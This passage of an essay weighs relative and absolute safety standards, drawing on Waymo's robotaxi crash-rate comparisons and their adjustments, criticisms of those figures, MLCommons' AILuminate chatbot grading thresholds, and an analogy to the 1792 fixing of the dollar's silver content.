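They then adjust for unreported crashes. Waymo must report any crash that involves an injury to the federal road safety agency, but people don't report 32% of theirs to the police. The researchers therefore divide the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

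The adjustment for location can matter even more. Human crash rates are higher in dense areas, where taxis do much of their driving. The researchers therefore weight the human crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. Suppose humans have 4 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 1 elsewhere. If they do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average rate is 1.6. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving there should be compared with a human rate of 3.1. If the fleet's own rate is 2, it would look 25% worse than human drivers before the adjustment and 35% better after it.

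Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are yearly averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so the benchmark is too low if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, and too high if they do a smaller share.

Confusing crashes with crashed vehicles is another possible source of error. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, there were 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 would make it look much worse than it is. Waymo uses the crashed-vehicle rate for its comparison.

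### Criticism of the comparison

When Waymo published results for its first 170 million miles, the transportation journalist Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered the data incomplete. Waymo answers such doubts by pointing to the federal reporting rules and to its data files, which anyone can download to repeat the calculations. This is a good answer to the suspicion that it hides injury crashes, because federal regulators can investigate and penalise missing reports.

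The answer is weaker for serious injuries. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms that it was, and marks the case "unknown" if it doesn't have the report before publishing. Recent serious crashes may therefore be missing. If three more were found, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%, so late reports are unlikely to change the main conclusion.

Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions. About 37% of the 271.3 million miles date from the first half of 2026, so a faulty new version could do considerable damage before the overall average showed it. The company correctly says dividing the miles would make the estimates less precise, but it now has enough miles to publish injury rates for each half-year.

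*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a check independent of the company's mileage. It uses reports from every company that files them to compare the mix of crash types for driverless cars with the mix for human drivers. The results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most. However, this method can't show that driverless cars crash less often, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

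Another objection is that the average human driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that addresses the problem of old cars. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. Waymo would also like a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

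### Relative and absolute standards

The best argument for a relative standard is that it compares real alternatives. A passenger who can't take a driverless taxi will usually ride with a human driver. If the taxi has fewer serious crashes than the human driver, using it prevents injuries, even if it is far from perfect. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that introducing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

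A relative standard is also attainable, because somebody has already met it, and the people who set it don't have to decide how many injuries or dangerous replies are acceptable. Hamilton had a similar advantage, because a dollar with the usual amount of silver didn't disturb existing debts and prices.

But existing performance may include faults that nobody would deliberately accept. Suppose drunk drivers account for 2% of all miles and crash 20 times as often per mile as sober ones. A driverless car that matched the average crash rate would therefore crash 38% more often than a sober driver, and its owner could still truthfully call it as safe as a human. Chatbots can also share faults. If every model gives the same dangerous answer to a question about medicines, the reference will too, so the grades will not show the problem.

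A relative standard also becomes easier to meet when existing performance gets worse. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives an American death rate of 1.13 per 100 million miles in 2018 and 1.34 in 2022. By RAND's method, a fleet with no deaths would have needed 265 million miles to show that it was as safe as the drivers of 2018, but only 224 million for those of 2022. The rate has since fallen to about 1.2, which makes the standard stricter again without any change in the driverless cars. MLCommons expects its reference to improve, but a new release based on less safe models would raise some chatbots' grades from Fair to Good.

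An absolute limit stays the same whatever other developers or drivers do. It can also show that none of the available systems is good enough, which a comparison among them can't. This matters most for severe harm. If every chatbot on the market helped people make biological weapons, one that performed better than the reference would still be unacceptable.

The limit in an absolute standard is hard to choose. AILuminate's limit for a grade of Excellent is 0.1%, which Ghosh and colleagues justify as a target that will encourage progress. That is reasonable for a prize, but it does not show that 0.1% is safe. The same limit applies to replies that help build weapons of mass destruction and to financial advice without a disclaimer. A proper justification would start from the harm. For example, if a chatbot receives a million requests a year for help with a certain crime, and the public would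 accept at most ten useful replies, the limit should be 0.001%. Few people would agree on the ten, and a grader with even a small rate of false alarms couldn't measure a rate that low without human checks.

A badly chosen limit can also cause harm. If human drivers have 100 serious crashes and driverless cars have 10 over the same distance, a limit of 5 would keep the driverless cars off the road and fail to prevent 90 crashes. A comparison with human drivers is therefore the better test of whether robotaxis should replace them. An absolute limit makes more sense for dangers that barely existed before the technology, such as detailed weapons advice from a chatbot, because there is no established practice worth copying.

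In 1792 Congress combined the two by taking the dollar's silver content from existing practice and writing it into law as a number of grains, so Spain could no longer lower the American standard by debasing its coins. A regulator could likewise fix its limit at the human crash rate of a particular year, and MLCommons could keep an old reference score alongside each new one. A fixed number will eventually become too lenient if performance improves, so the regulator might tighten it after good years and never loosen it. The limit should then follow an average over several years, because otherwise one lucky year would make it permanently stricter.
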